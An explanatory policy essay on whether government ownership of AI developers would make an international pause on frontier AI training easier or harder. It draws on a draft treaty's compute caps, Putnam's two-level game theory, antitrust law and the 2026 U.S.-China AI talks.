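# Whether state-owned AI developers make international pause agreements easier or harder

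## What a pause agreement would require and how far states own AI developers

In a pause agreement, states agree to stop or cap the training of more capable AI systems for a time. A state-owned AI developer trains AI models and has a government as its sole or controlling shareholder. The idea of a pause comes from the debate about the dangers of advanced AI, and state ownership from the debate about who should profit from it. In 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly discussing a shareholding in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, while the United States and China prepared their first official AI talks in more than two years. Both debates bear on whether government ownership of developers would make a pause easier or harder to agree on and keep.

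One claim is that state ownership makes a pause agreement easier because a government can stop the developers it owns and open them to foreign inspectors. The opposing claim is that a government earns money when developers it owns continue training, so rival governments will doubt its promise to stop. A third view is that the important factor is how much control a government has over its developers, which can be a great deal even if it owns no shares in them. Few authors have argued this exact question, so much of the argument on every side is inferred from related subjects such as arms control, tobacco and oil. The answer also depends on what a pause would require developers to do and how much of the industry governments own today.

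### What the agreement would limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed drafts of a pause agreement, with a full treaty text and commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The treaty is meant to keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until researchers know how to build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

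The main instrument is a cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the draft, anyone may train a model using less than 10^22 FLOP without approval. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval, and the authorities of the member states monitor the run. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

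These thresholds are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, took about 5 × 10^24. Neither was the most capable model of its time, yet both used four or five times as much compute as the cap allows. A frontier developer, meaning one that trains models at or near the most capable level of the day, would therefore have to stop training such models, though it could go on running and selling the ones it already has. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous model, and because they think setting the cap too high would do far more damage than setting it too low. They also expect better algorithms and data to make a model trained at the cap more capable, possibly much more, by the time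 an agreement took effect. Negotiators could change the thresholds before or after signing.

A second limit concerns chips. Outside monitored sites, nobody may keep a cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent. The H100 is an Nvidia processor for AI work, and 16 of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Some rough arithmetic shows how the chip limit supports the training limit. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in low-precision arithmetic, and a well-run training job gets perhaps half of that out of it. Sixteen chips then manage 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, and

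10^24 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 6 × 10^7 seconds,

which is about two years. The same cluster would pass the lower threshold of 10^22 in about a week. So a small hidden cluster could easily escape the duty to ask for approval, but somebody who wanted to break the outright ban in a reasonable time would need many clusters working together, and those are harder to hide.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as hardware. It would prohibit research that advances AI toward superintelligence, because better algorithms could make models more capable even with a cap in place. It would also prohibit research that would hinder verification, the methods by which each party checks that the others comply. Intelligence services and domestic police would find existing chips using mandatory reporting, supply-chain records and data on power consumption. Inspectors would have continuous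 physical access to the chips until engineers can build tamper-resistant monitoring into the hardware.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Others could join later. The draft centres on these two countries because most frontier development happens there, but it has to cover every country eventually. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, a developer in a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Members could pressure holdouts with sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, disrupt their projects.

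The agreement would require a developer to cancel its planned training runs, declare its chips, let inspectors into its data centres and drop whole lines of research, with no date on which the restrictions end. Scher and colleagues concede that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets, require the United States to give up its lead and risk leaks of sensitive information through inspection. A government that signed would have to make every developer on its territory comply. Owning those developers could help it do so, but could also give it a reason not to want to.

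Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adopts the idea of a compute cap and asks how it would end. Finke notes that a cap alone is not a pause, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models under it. A survey of earlier treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, found none with specific criteria for voiding the whole treaty. Their exit rules mainly cover states that want to leave before the goal is reached. Finke recommends a fixed period, with the parties founding a new organisation at the start. When the period ends, that organisation would specify the conditions under which development can safely continue.

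A party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took around four months, so members would have time to resume training and stay ahead. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of notice periods among 86 international agreements that earlier researchers analysed.

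Finke assumes, as the pessimistic case, that no party has the technical means to switch off another's AI infrastructure, so a party's main reason to comply is the damage a violation would do to its reputation. Such an agreement depends heavily on whether governments believe each other. If government shareholding weakened that trust, it would do more harm to this kind of agreement than to one with hardware locks. Finke also expects organisations with an economic stake in frontier AI to work hard at meeting the formal condition for lifting the cap, whether or not the danger has passed, and expects developers who foresee the end of the cap to use the time to prepare. Finke is referring to non-state organisations, but it seems fair to infer that a government with shares in a developer would come to have some of the same interest, and it would also have a vote on the cap.

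### Where diplomacy stands

The official U.S.-China talks of 2026 are about much smaller things. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, and the Lima understanding was still the two governments' only concrete one on AI when the roadmap appeared.

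The gap lasted until Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, thought it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Reuters that the first meeting was unlikely to solve any major problem and that the two sides might try to agree on basic terms, such as the definition of a frontier model (also reported in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). Any cap on frontier training would need such a definition to work.

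Some people in the AI industry pressed for stronger measures. Staff at AI companies circulated a petition in July 2026, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for governments to pace AI development. The Chinese government rejected the call.

At their Washington summit in late September, the two governments agreed on something more limited: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Commentators likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would tell the other. The White House announced that both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese State Council's statement still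 used "AI", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) saw no major breakthrough in the summit as a whole. It quoted a Beijing analyst, Wang Zichen, who read the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy, which is a reasonable aim after what happened to the Geneva channel.

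US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China for Washington, told an audience in New York on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control of the technology. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September that new guardrails did not appeal to him, because the United States should keep its lead. The same outlet's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) says the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

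Even the incident channel raises the question of how much control governments have over AI developers. Bessent wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), though no public statement said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Private companies own the leading American models, so Washington will usually need a company to report an incident before it can warn Beijing. An agreement to stop training would depend much more on a government's control over its developers than an agreement to share warnings does.

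Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC afterwards that both thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that on the same day Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. Xi sounded more open to cooperation than Trump, but calling for coordination commits a government to little, and Beijing had turned down Amodei's call only weeks before.

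The most definite result came out a day later, when Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This extends the Lima understanding from nuclear weapons to military action in general. It restricts how armed forces use AI but not the training of new models.

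The chip trade moved in the other direction. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. Bessent also said that China was ordering few H200s, the second-tier Nvidia chips it may still buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own supply, which he thought was probably many years behind. For a future pause, Scher and colleagues rely on a concentrated supply chain to track new chips, and outsiders would find a separate Chinese one harder to follow. But a weak domestic supply would limit how much a Chinese developer could train in secret.

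As of early December, neither government seems to have announced that the dialogue's November session took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reports that tariff cuts and the trade truce are the unfinished business for that meeting.

### Forms of state ownership

People use "state ownership" for arrangements that have little in common.

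- A government laboratory is part of the state. Officials set its budget and its programme, and it has no outside shareholders.
- A majority holding gives a government more than half of the votes in a company, and with them the power to choose the board and, through the board, the managers.
- A voting minority holding gives a government some votes and perhaps a seat on the board. It can argue, and sometimes block, but it cannot give orders.
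- A passive stake gives a government income from its shares and no say in decisions.
- A golden share is a special share that lets a government veto named decisions, whatever fraction of the company it owns. The US government has held one in the steelmaker U.S. Steel since Nippon Steel of Japan bought the company in 2025.
- Control without ownership means that a government directs a private company by law, licence, contract or pressure. Many writers call this soft nationalisation.

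The forms of ownership on this list differ in how much power they give the state to issue orders and how much income it gets from continued training, and a state can have one without much of the other. A passive stake brings income without power, and even a very large holding is passive if it carries no votes. A golden share can bring power with almost no income, but only if its veto covers training runs, which can't be assumed. A veto over the location of a head office, for example, wouldn't help. The claim that ownership helps a pause is mostly about power, and the claim that it hurts is largely about income, so it matters whether "state ownership" means a 5% passive stake or a national laboratory.

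### Who owns what

State ownership of AI developers is currently highest in countries whose participation in a pause would matter least at first. The two countries that would have to found an agreement like the one the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed own little or nothing of their leading developers, and the clearest cases of full state ownership are in the Gulf.

In the United States the matter has not got beyond proposals. Chen (2026), in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake in OpenAI*, reported in early June that the parties had not settled the details of a possible deal. A month later the *Financial Times* had a number. CNN's account of that story, NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026), describes early conversations about a 5% stake in OpenAI. Investors had valued the company at $852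 billion in March, so the stake would be worth

0.05 × $852 billion = $42.6 billion.

Under the plan, each of the leading American AI developers would put 5% of its equity into a single government fund. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the idea, arguing that the public would share directly in the gains from AI, but it was unclear whether OpenAI's rivals did. OpenAI had already argued for a "public wealth fund" in a policy paper in April. Executives suggested modeling the plan on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue in financial markets and pays residents a yearly dividend.

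A fund modeled on Alaska's would hold a passive or nearly passive stake in the developers. It would give the federal government, and perhaps every citizen through dividends, an income that rises with the developers' value, but it would give officials no new power to halt a training run. The administration was already delaying some model releases that summer without owning any shares in the companies.

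The administration has shown an interest in owning parts of companies, acquiring 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth about five times as much. An equity agreement on the scale of the OpenAI proposal would probably need an act of Congress, according to NBC Palm Springs. No such act or final agreement seems to have followed by early December. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares on the stock market when the talks became public. A listing would complicate the plan because each company would have to answer to many more shareholders for any equity it gave away.

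Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further, with a bill that sets the public share at 50%. At OpenAI's March valuation, that stake would be worth $426 billion. The government's control would depend on the votes that come with the shares. With exactly half of the votes, under ordinary majority rules, it could defeat any shareholder proposal but could not pass one alone. It might therefore be able to keep a company from changing course, but it could not make the company stop. With one more vote, it would hold a majority and could replace the board.

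Gulf governments founded their own AI developers. Abu Dhabi's government funds the Technology Innovation Institute, a research laboratory that trains the Falcon family of models. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched the AI company Humain in 2025. Neither developer has trained a model that competes with the best American or Chinese ones. Both still matter to a pause because of the third-country problem that Scher and colleagues describe, in which a well-funded follower has time to catch up once the leaders stop. In the Gulf, the follower and the government that would have to restrain it are nearly the same party. Gulf states also hold shares in the leaders. MGX, a state-backed investor from Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI, which gives a foreign government a financial interest in what an American developer does.

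China has a state-funded laboratory in Shanghai that trains its own models, and so does the state-owned operator China Telecom. The company that foreign observers watch most closely, DeepSeek, is private. A Chinese state fund reportedly invested 980 million yuan in it at a valuation of 350 billion yuan. If those figures are right, the fund's share is

980 million ÷ 350 billion ≈ 0.0028,

or about 0.3%, a far smaller fraction than the 5% under discussion in Washington. A holding of that size carries next to no voting weight unless special rights come with it, and the income from it would hardly register in a national budget. If Beijing can order DeepSeek to stop a training run, and few people would bet against that, the power does not come from these shares.

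## The case that state ownership makes a pause easier

A government that signs a pause agreement promises that its country's AI developers will comply, and the case for state ownership is that the government is better able to keep that promise if it owns them.

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) gave political scientists the standard way to think about this problem, which is to treat international bargaining as a two-level game. At Level I, negotiators from different countries reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each of them has to get it accepted at home, which Putnam calls ratification. This includes any process, formal or informal, through which a country endorses or carries out the deal, not just a vote in parliament. If a debtor government agrees an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and the country's unions refuse to cooperate, ratification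 has failed in Putnam's sense.

A government's win-set is the set of agreements that would gain enough support at home. Two governments can strike a deal only if their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. When win-sets are small, talks can fail, or a government can sign an agreement that it then fails to deliver. Putnam calls the second outcome involuntary defection, in which a government cannot keep its promise because ratification failed at home. In voluntary defection, the government could comply but chooses not to.

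Putnam thought the fear of involuntary defection could be as fatal to cooperation as the fear of cheating. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. In the mid-1980s, German officials doubted that the Reagan administration could deliver any deficit cut it might promise, however sincere the president was. Putnam considered the United States especially prone to this problem because its constitution separates the executive from the legislature and 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty.

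### How a private developer can break a government's promise

Putnam wrote about trade, budgets and oil prices, so applying his theory to AI developers is a fairly direct inference. He expected that when a deal's burdens fall mainly on a few groups, those groups would have special influence over its ratification. He also expected the groups that lose little without a deal to be the most sceptical of it. A frontier developer that wants to keep training belongs to both groups.

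A private developer could sue to block the government's order to pause, and if a judge suspended the order, training would continue for as long as the case lasted. It could also lobby Congress to withhold the law or the money that the agreement needs. Anthropic and OpenAI each spent more on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter, with Anthropic spending $1.6 million, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. A developer could also move its training runs to a country outside the agreement, or ignore the order and train in secret.

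All of these would look much the same from Beijing, because in each case American training continues after Washington promised to stop it. Putnam notes that outsiders often struggle to tell voluntary defection from involuntary defection, and that a cunning negotiator may pass off a deliberate breach as an involuntary one.

The number of developers makes this worse. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that if even one major developer refuses to slow down, almost as much risk remains. Suppose a country has five frontier developers, and each has a 90% chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that all five comply is

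0.9^5 ≈ 0.59.

Suppose a government that has agreed to a pause has a 90% chance of getting each of five private AI companies to comply. If those chances were independent, the chance that all five comply would be about 59%. The 90% is made up, and the chances would not really be independent, since one court ruling could free all five from the pause. Still, a government could be fairly confident about each company and have little better than even odds of keeping its commitment. If it owned all five, compliance would depend mainly on one decision.

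### An order instead of a law

A government that wholly owns an AI developer can stop a training run without a new law. It can tell the managers to cancel the run and replace them if they refuse. Among politicians, Senator Bernie Sanders comes closest to this argument. Presenting his bill for a 50% public stake, he wrote that voting shares and board seats would let the government "block decisions that hurt our citizens and push for policies that help them" (quoted in *AI*, by the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the plan). Applying this to a large training run is an inference. The run would also have to come before the board, and many companies leave such choices to their managers.

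Recent events show why a government might want to avoid passing a law. Amodei called for a slowdown in a September essay, and other industry leaders soon backed him. In a second essay at the end of November, he proposed that the government have authority to block training runs and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Several of the largest developers were by then asking for limits, but *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a republished Axios article, points out that eleven weeks had passed without any new law.

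But the government would have to become an owner first, and that takes legislation too. For the OpenAI proposal alone, American Action Forum expects that Congress would have to create the fund, choose an agency to hold the shares and set rules for investing and spending the money. The fight in Congress would therefore come earlier, which may help, because a vote to give citizens a share of AI profits is probably easier to win than a vote to shut down training. Both Trump and Sanders already favour some kind of public stake. However, a law written to pay dividends may create only passive stakes.

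A government that owned its AI developers would also have fewer domestic opponents to satisfy, though this too is an inference. If Washington could order its developers to stop, it could carry out a political understanding with Beijing without a Senate-approved treaty or an implementing law from Congress. Courts and shareholders would have fewer chances to interfere. A formal treaty would still need a two-thirds majority in the Senate.

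### Who bears the loss

Stopping a frontier developer would destroy much of its value. Private shareholders could demand compensation, and in the United States they could argue in court that the halt took their property. If the state were the only shareholder, the loss would fall on the public budget and no outside investor would have a claim. None of the advocates of public ownership discussed below makes this argument, though it follows from what they propose.

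The government would normally have to pay for the shares when it acquired them, which reduces the saving. It would pay much less if investors had already lost faith in the developers, which is when Schneier and Sanders want the government to nationalize them in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*.

Buying the developers would also leave out many of the people who stand to lose from a pause. About 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI this summer, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Much of that value lies in chipmakers, cloud providers and data centre builders, whose shareholders would still have strong reason to oppose a pause.

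### The antitrust obstacle to stopping together

American developers could in principle agree among themselves to stop, without waiting for the government, but antitrust law makes this legally risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, which means no justification is considered. An agreement to limit output is a standard example.

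*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why a joint pause could fall into this category. It examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk, because there is no agreement. The risk rises sharply once the companies commit to stopping. Commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for leaving would make a pause hold, but they are also evidence that the companies made a deal to restrict output.

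Safety may not be a strong defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more lenient with AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

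On September 18, within a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers brought a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make paid AI subscriptions less valuable (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses and rely on executives' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs present this as proof that the companies knew the risk and went ahead. No court seems to have ruled on the claim yet.

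The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they can coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. When a business lobby asked a group of antitrust experts in November, hardly any wanted Congress to write a special exemption, though many thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026)).

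However, guidance would not stop private plaintiffs or claims under state law. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a Just Security article by people who helped to shape the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, gives this as one argument for that bipartisan bill from July. The bill would protect companies that coordinate a delay in developing or releasing AI to address listed security risks, including a serious loss of human oversight. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department first and, if sued, prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those risks.

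State ownership could remove the antitrust problem. American courts treat a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary as a single actor, which cannot conspire with itself. If the government owned every frontier developer outright, courts would presumably treat a joint halt as one owner's decision about its own business. A 5% stake in each company would not have this effect, because the companies would remain separate competitors.

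In a related warning, American Action Forum argues that government directors on the boards of rival companies would all answer to the same shareholder, so they would have a reason to manage the industry as a whole instead of helping one company beat the others. The think tank expects this to slow innovation, which would appeal to someone who wants a pause.

The antitrust advantage of state ownership probably matters less to an international pause than to a voluntary one. Felstead notes that developers would clearly not be conspiring if they stopped because a statute required it. A government that carried out a pause agreement by law would therefore solve the antitrust problem without buying the developers. Ownership would help most if developers needed to stop together while diplomats were still negotiating.

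### What the other side would gain

State ownership would appeal to a foreign government mainly because it would give that government one party to hold responsible. Putnam argues that negotiators are more credible when they have shown that they can deliver at home, and a government that owns its developers can show this more easily. It also loses an excuse, because while Washington can say that it did its best if a private company breaks the cap, Beijing will reasonably treat a breach by a federal laboratory as Washington's own.

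State ownership would make it harder for a government to blame somebody else for a violation. This would matter a great deal under the kind of agreement Finke describes, where the main penalty is damage to reputation. Neither Finke nor Putnam draws this conclusion about ownership, but it may be the most valuable part of the case, because it means state ownership would make deliberate breaches more damaging to a government's reputation as well as making involuntary ones less likely.

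State ownership would make a deal more likely, but Washington might not see that as a gain, because the terms could be worse for it. Putnam, following the economist Thomas Schelling, observes that constraints at home can strengthen a government's bargaining position abroad. During the Panama Canal talks, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. If the state owned the AI companies, an American negotiator could no longer argue that they would never agree, and might have to concede more.

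A state can also open the sites it owns to inspectors. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires continuous physical access to chips. A private company might have legal grounds to keep foreign officials out of its data centres, but a state that owned the building and employed the staff could let them in. Private developers can consent to inspection too, and Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, but a company could later withdraw its consent.

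### Who argues for government ownership, and why

Most people who want governments to run AI developers want it for reasons other than a pause. The best-known argument is in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expected the US government to take charge of building superintelligence within a few years, though perhaps through contracts and joint ventures instead of formal nationalisation. He argued that start-ups could not protect the secrets from China and should not hold that much power. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he thought it could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

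Aschenbrenner's argument connects a government project to an agreement with China, but in an order that hardly suits a pause. He thought an early treaty unrealistic because, in a close race, either side could break out of it and gain a decisive advantage. The United States would have to build up its lead first and offer an agreement only after winning. Scher and colleagues want both countries to stop before either gets that far. Supporters of a pause can still take from Aschenbrenner's argument the idea that a government with a secure lead could give up some of it to work on safety.

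In August 2026, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed that the government turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies if the markets reject them. They argued that the companies may never be profitable. They would split each company into something like a national laboratory, which would develop the models under congressional oversight, and something like a public water or power utility, which would run the data centres.

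Schneier and Sanders want AI that serves the public, and they want to save the companies because they think the products are too valuable to lose. They come closest to proposing a pause when they suggest that, without competition between companies, the country could limit the resources it spends on training according to the costs and benefits to the public. They also want the laboratories to pursue usefulness instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. A laboratory with that mission might have less to lose from a cap on frontier training, though Schneier and Sanders do not make this argument.

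Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives another reason. If the first organisation to build AGI gained overwhelming power, a democratic government would have a better claim to use that power than a chief executive would. The note therefore favours a project led by governments, preferably a coalition of democracies under a temporary arrangement, but leaves open whether that is best overall. It also cautions that a government can watch a private developer and step in if it becomes too powerful, while nobody in the country has the same control over the government's own project.

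In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) starts from the danger of AI, calling it a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. This is closer to the concerns behind a pause, but it is hard to find a developed argument that states should nationalise developers in order to halt them by international agreement.

People who want a slowdown mostly ask for measures other than state ownership. The staff petition of July called on Washington to support an international framework, because competition keeps any company from slowing down alone. Leicht says the government would have to remove the legal barriers to coordination, turn the industry's consensus into binding rules and eventually make those rules international, but does not list buying the companies.

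### What the case depends on

The argument is strongest when a government owns and fully controls all of its country's frontier developers. One private company outside the arrangement could bring back most of the risk. Owning every developer would be awkward in the United States, where Google and Meta develop AI inside much larger businesses. The government would have to buy those businesses whole or split off their AI divisions.

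The government would also have to control researchers who can leave. Schneier and Sanders want to bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service, and suggest that anyone unhappy with that can go elsewhere. That may be fine for their purposes, but it is a problem for a pause, because researchers who left could take what they know to a private developer or another country, and the government would again need laws and foreign cooperation to stop them.

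A government that began taking over its AI developers only after signing a pause agreement could face the lawsuits and the fight in Congress that ownership was supposed to avoid. If only one government owned its developers, the other could still fail to make its private developers pause, which would give the first government a reason to resume training.

Above all, the officials in charge have to want a pause and keep wanting it. Putnam warns against treating "the state" as a single mind, since ministers and agencies disagree about what the national interest requires. A finance ministry that relies on income from AI might oppose a halt as firmly as any private shareholder. State ownership can prevent only those breaches that the government wants to stop but otherwise could not.

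## The case that state ownership makes a pause harder

When a government owns its AI developers, fewer people at home can break its promise to pause, but the government itself has more reasons to break it. A halt would reduce the value of something it owns, and leaders who had presented the developers as a national achievement would lose face by stopping them. The officials who checked compliance would work for the owner, which could cancel its order to halt as quickly as it gave it. An opponent of state ownership can therefore expect more deliberate breaches by the government, even if breaches it didn't choose become rarer.

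### What a halt would cost the owner

Investors value a frontier developer largely for the models they expect it to build, so a government with shares would bear part of the loss from a cap on training.

The newsletter scenarica, in *The Shareholder's Brake*, gives the fullest account of this incentive. It compares the proposed 5% stake in OpenAI with the Alaskan oil fund that inspired it. Alaska never had to decide whether its oil was too dangerous to sell. A government that owns a bank or a carmaker rarely faces a conflict either, because it wants the company to be healthy both as its regulator and as its shareholder. An AI regulator, however, sometimes has to hold back a product that would sell well. Suppose it delays a release for six months and OpenAI's valuation falls by 10%. The government's $42.6 billion stake would lose

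0.10 × $42.6 billion ≈ $4.3 billion.

A fund manager with a duty to earn returns would have to point out that loss whenever officials discussed a delay. The newsletter predicts that officials would resist this pressure in any single case but gradually give way over many.

A pause would expose them to this kind of repeated pressure. Under a cap with no end date, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, whether to keep forgoing the money would come up again with each new administration and each budget. Still, Washington could easily absorb a loss of $4 billion, so a 5% stake probably wouldn't be decisive.

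The Sanders bill would create a much stronger interest in continued training. According to Wu (2026) in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, it would give the government half of every "systemically important" company, from AI developers to chipmakers, with the aim of making annual payments to every American. A pause would hurt the chipmakers too, and a president who agreed to one might have to tell voters why their payments were shrinking. Dividends may be the easiest way to get public ownership through Congress, but they would give every voter a small reason to want training to continue.

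The government might also hold its shares for a long time. In *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, Klaassen (2026) counts federal stakes in 40 companies and describes them as bids for control without an exit strategy. By contrast, the stakes the Treasury took during the 2008 financial crisis were meant to be temporary and mostly carried no votes. According to scenarica, everyone understood at the time that a permanent owner would be compromised as a regulator.

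Several commentators warned of this conflict of interest in the summer of 2026. Nat Purser, who advises on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, feared that the government would become less willing to enforce safety rules if doing so cut the value of its investment. *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) makes the same point about any rule that would lower a government-backed company's valuation. Michael Bloomberg, the media owner and former mayor of New York, argued that government stakes would turn Washington from a regulator into an investor with a profit motive, according to ChinaTechNews' *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan* (2026). American Action Forum expects government shareholders to push for higher returns, and notes that Washington has never before taken direct stakes in an industry's most dominant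 firms.

These are predictions, mostly from people who oppose state ownership for other reasons, such as competition or free speech. Huddleston and DeHaven write for the libertarian Cato Institute and want light regulation of AI whoever owns it. None of the four was writing about an international pause. But a pause would cost shareholders far more than an ordinary safety rule, so if the warnings are correct about safety rules, they should apply even more strongly to a pause.

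### A national project is hard to stop

A state-owned project may be harder to pause because the government would disappoint the public it has spent years asking to support it, whereas a company that stops training disappoints its investors. Few writers on AI have developed this argument about prestige, but Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson come close in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), where they consider what would happen if the West merged its separate AGI projects into one.

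One argument is based on the size of the American lead over China. A country that is far ahead has time to slow down when AI is about as capable as humans but not yet superintelligent, a period when safety work is especially valuable. Putting all Western computing power into one project should speed up American development, which could make a later pause easier by giving the United States more time to spare.

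However, they see several ways this could fail. China might centralise its own development in response, perhaps more efficiently, so that the American lead stayed the same or shrank. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow the American project. China might also try to slow the project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, or try harder to steal the trained models.

The government might not use even a longer lead to slow down. Hadshar and Davidson think that if it merged the projects in order to build AGI before China, slowing down at the crucial time might be politically harder, because the race narrative would have become stronger. They are discussing a unilateral slowdown, but a pause agreement would presumably be at least as hard politically, because a president who had justified a huge public project as the way to beat China would have to persuade the public to accept stopping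 alongside China.

Hadshar and Davidson are very unsure of their conclusions. They call the overall effect on racing with China unclear, but their best guess is that centralising AI development would intensify it. They write that they might be wrong if China lacked the computing power to compete or if the United States merged its projects surprisingly well. They also say that no one should be very confident that centralising would be good.

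Hadshar and Davidson guess that a single Western AI project would probably be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power. The project would have no Western competitor and little incentive to sell its best systems to anyone else. It would also be closer to the government than several companies would be. They fear that a small group could use such a project to seize permanent control of the country. Someone who shares that fear might oppose a state monopoly on AI even if it made a pause easier.

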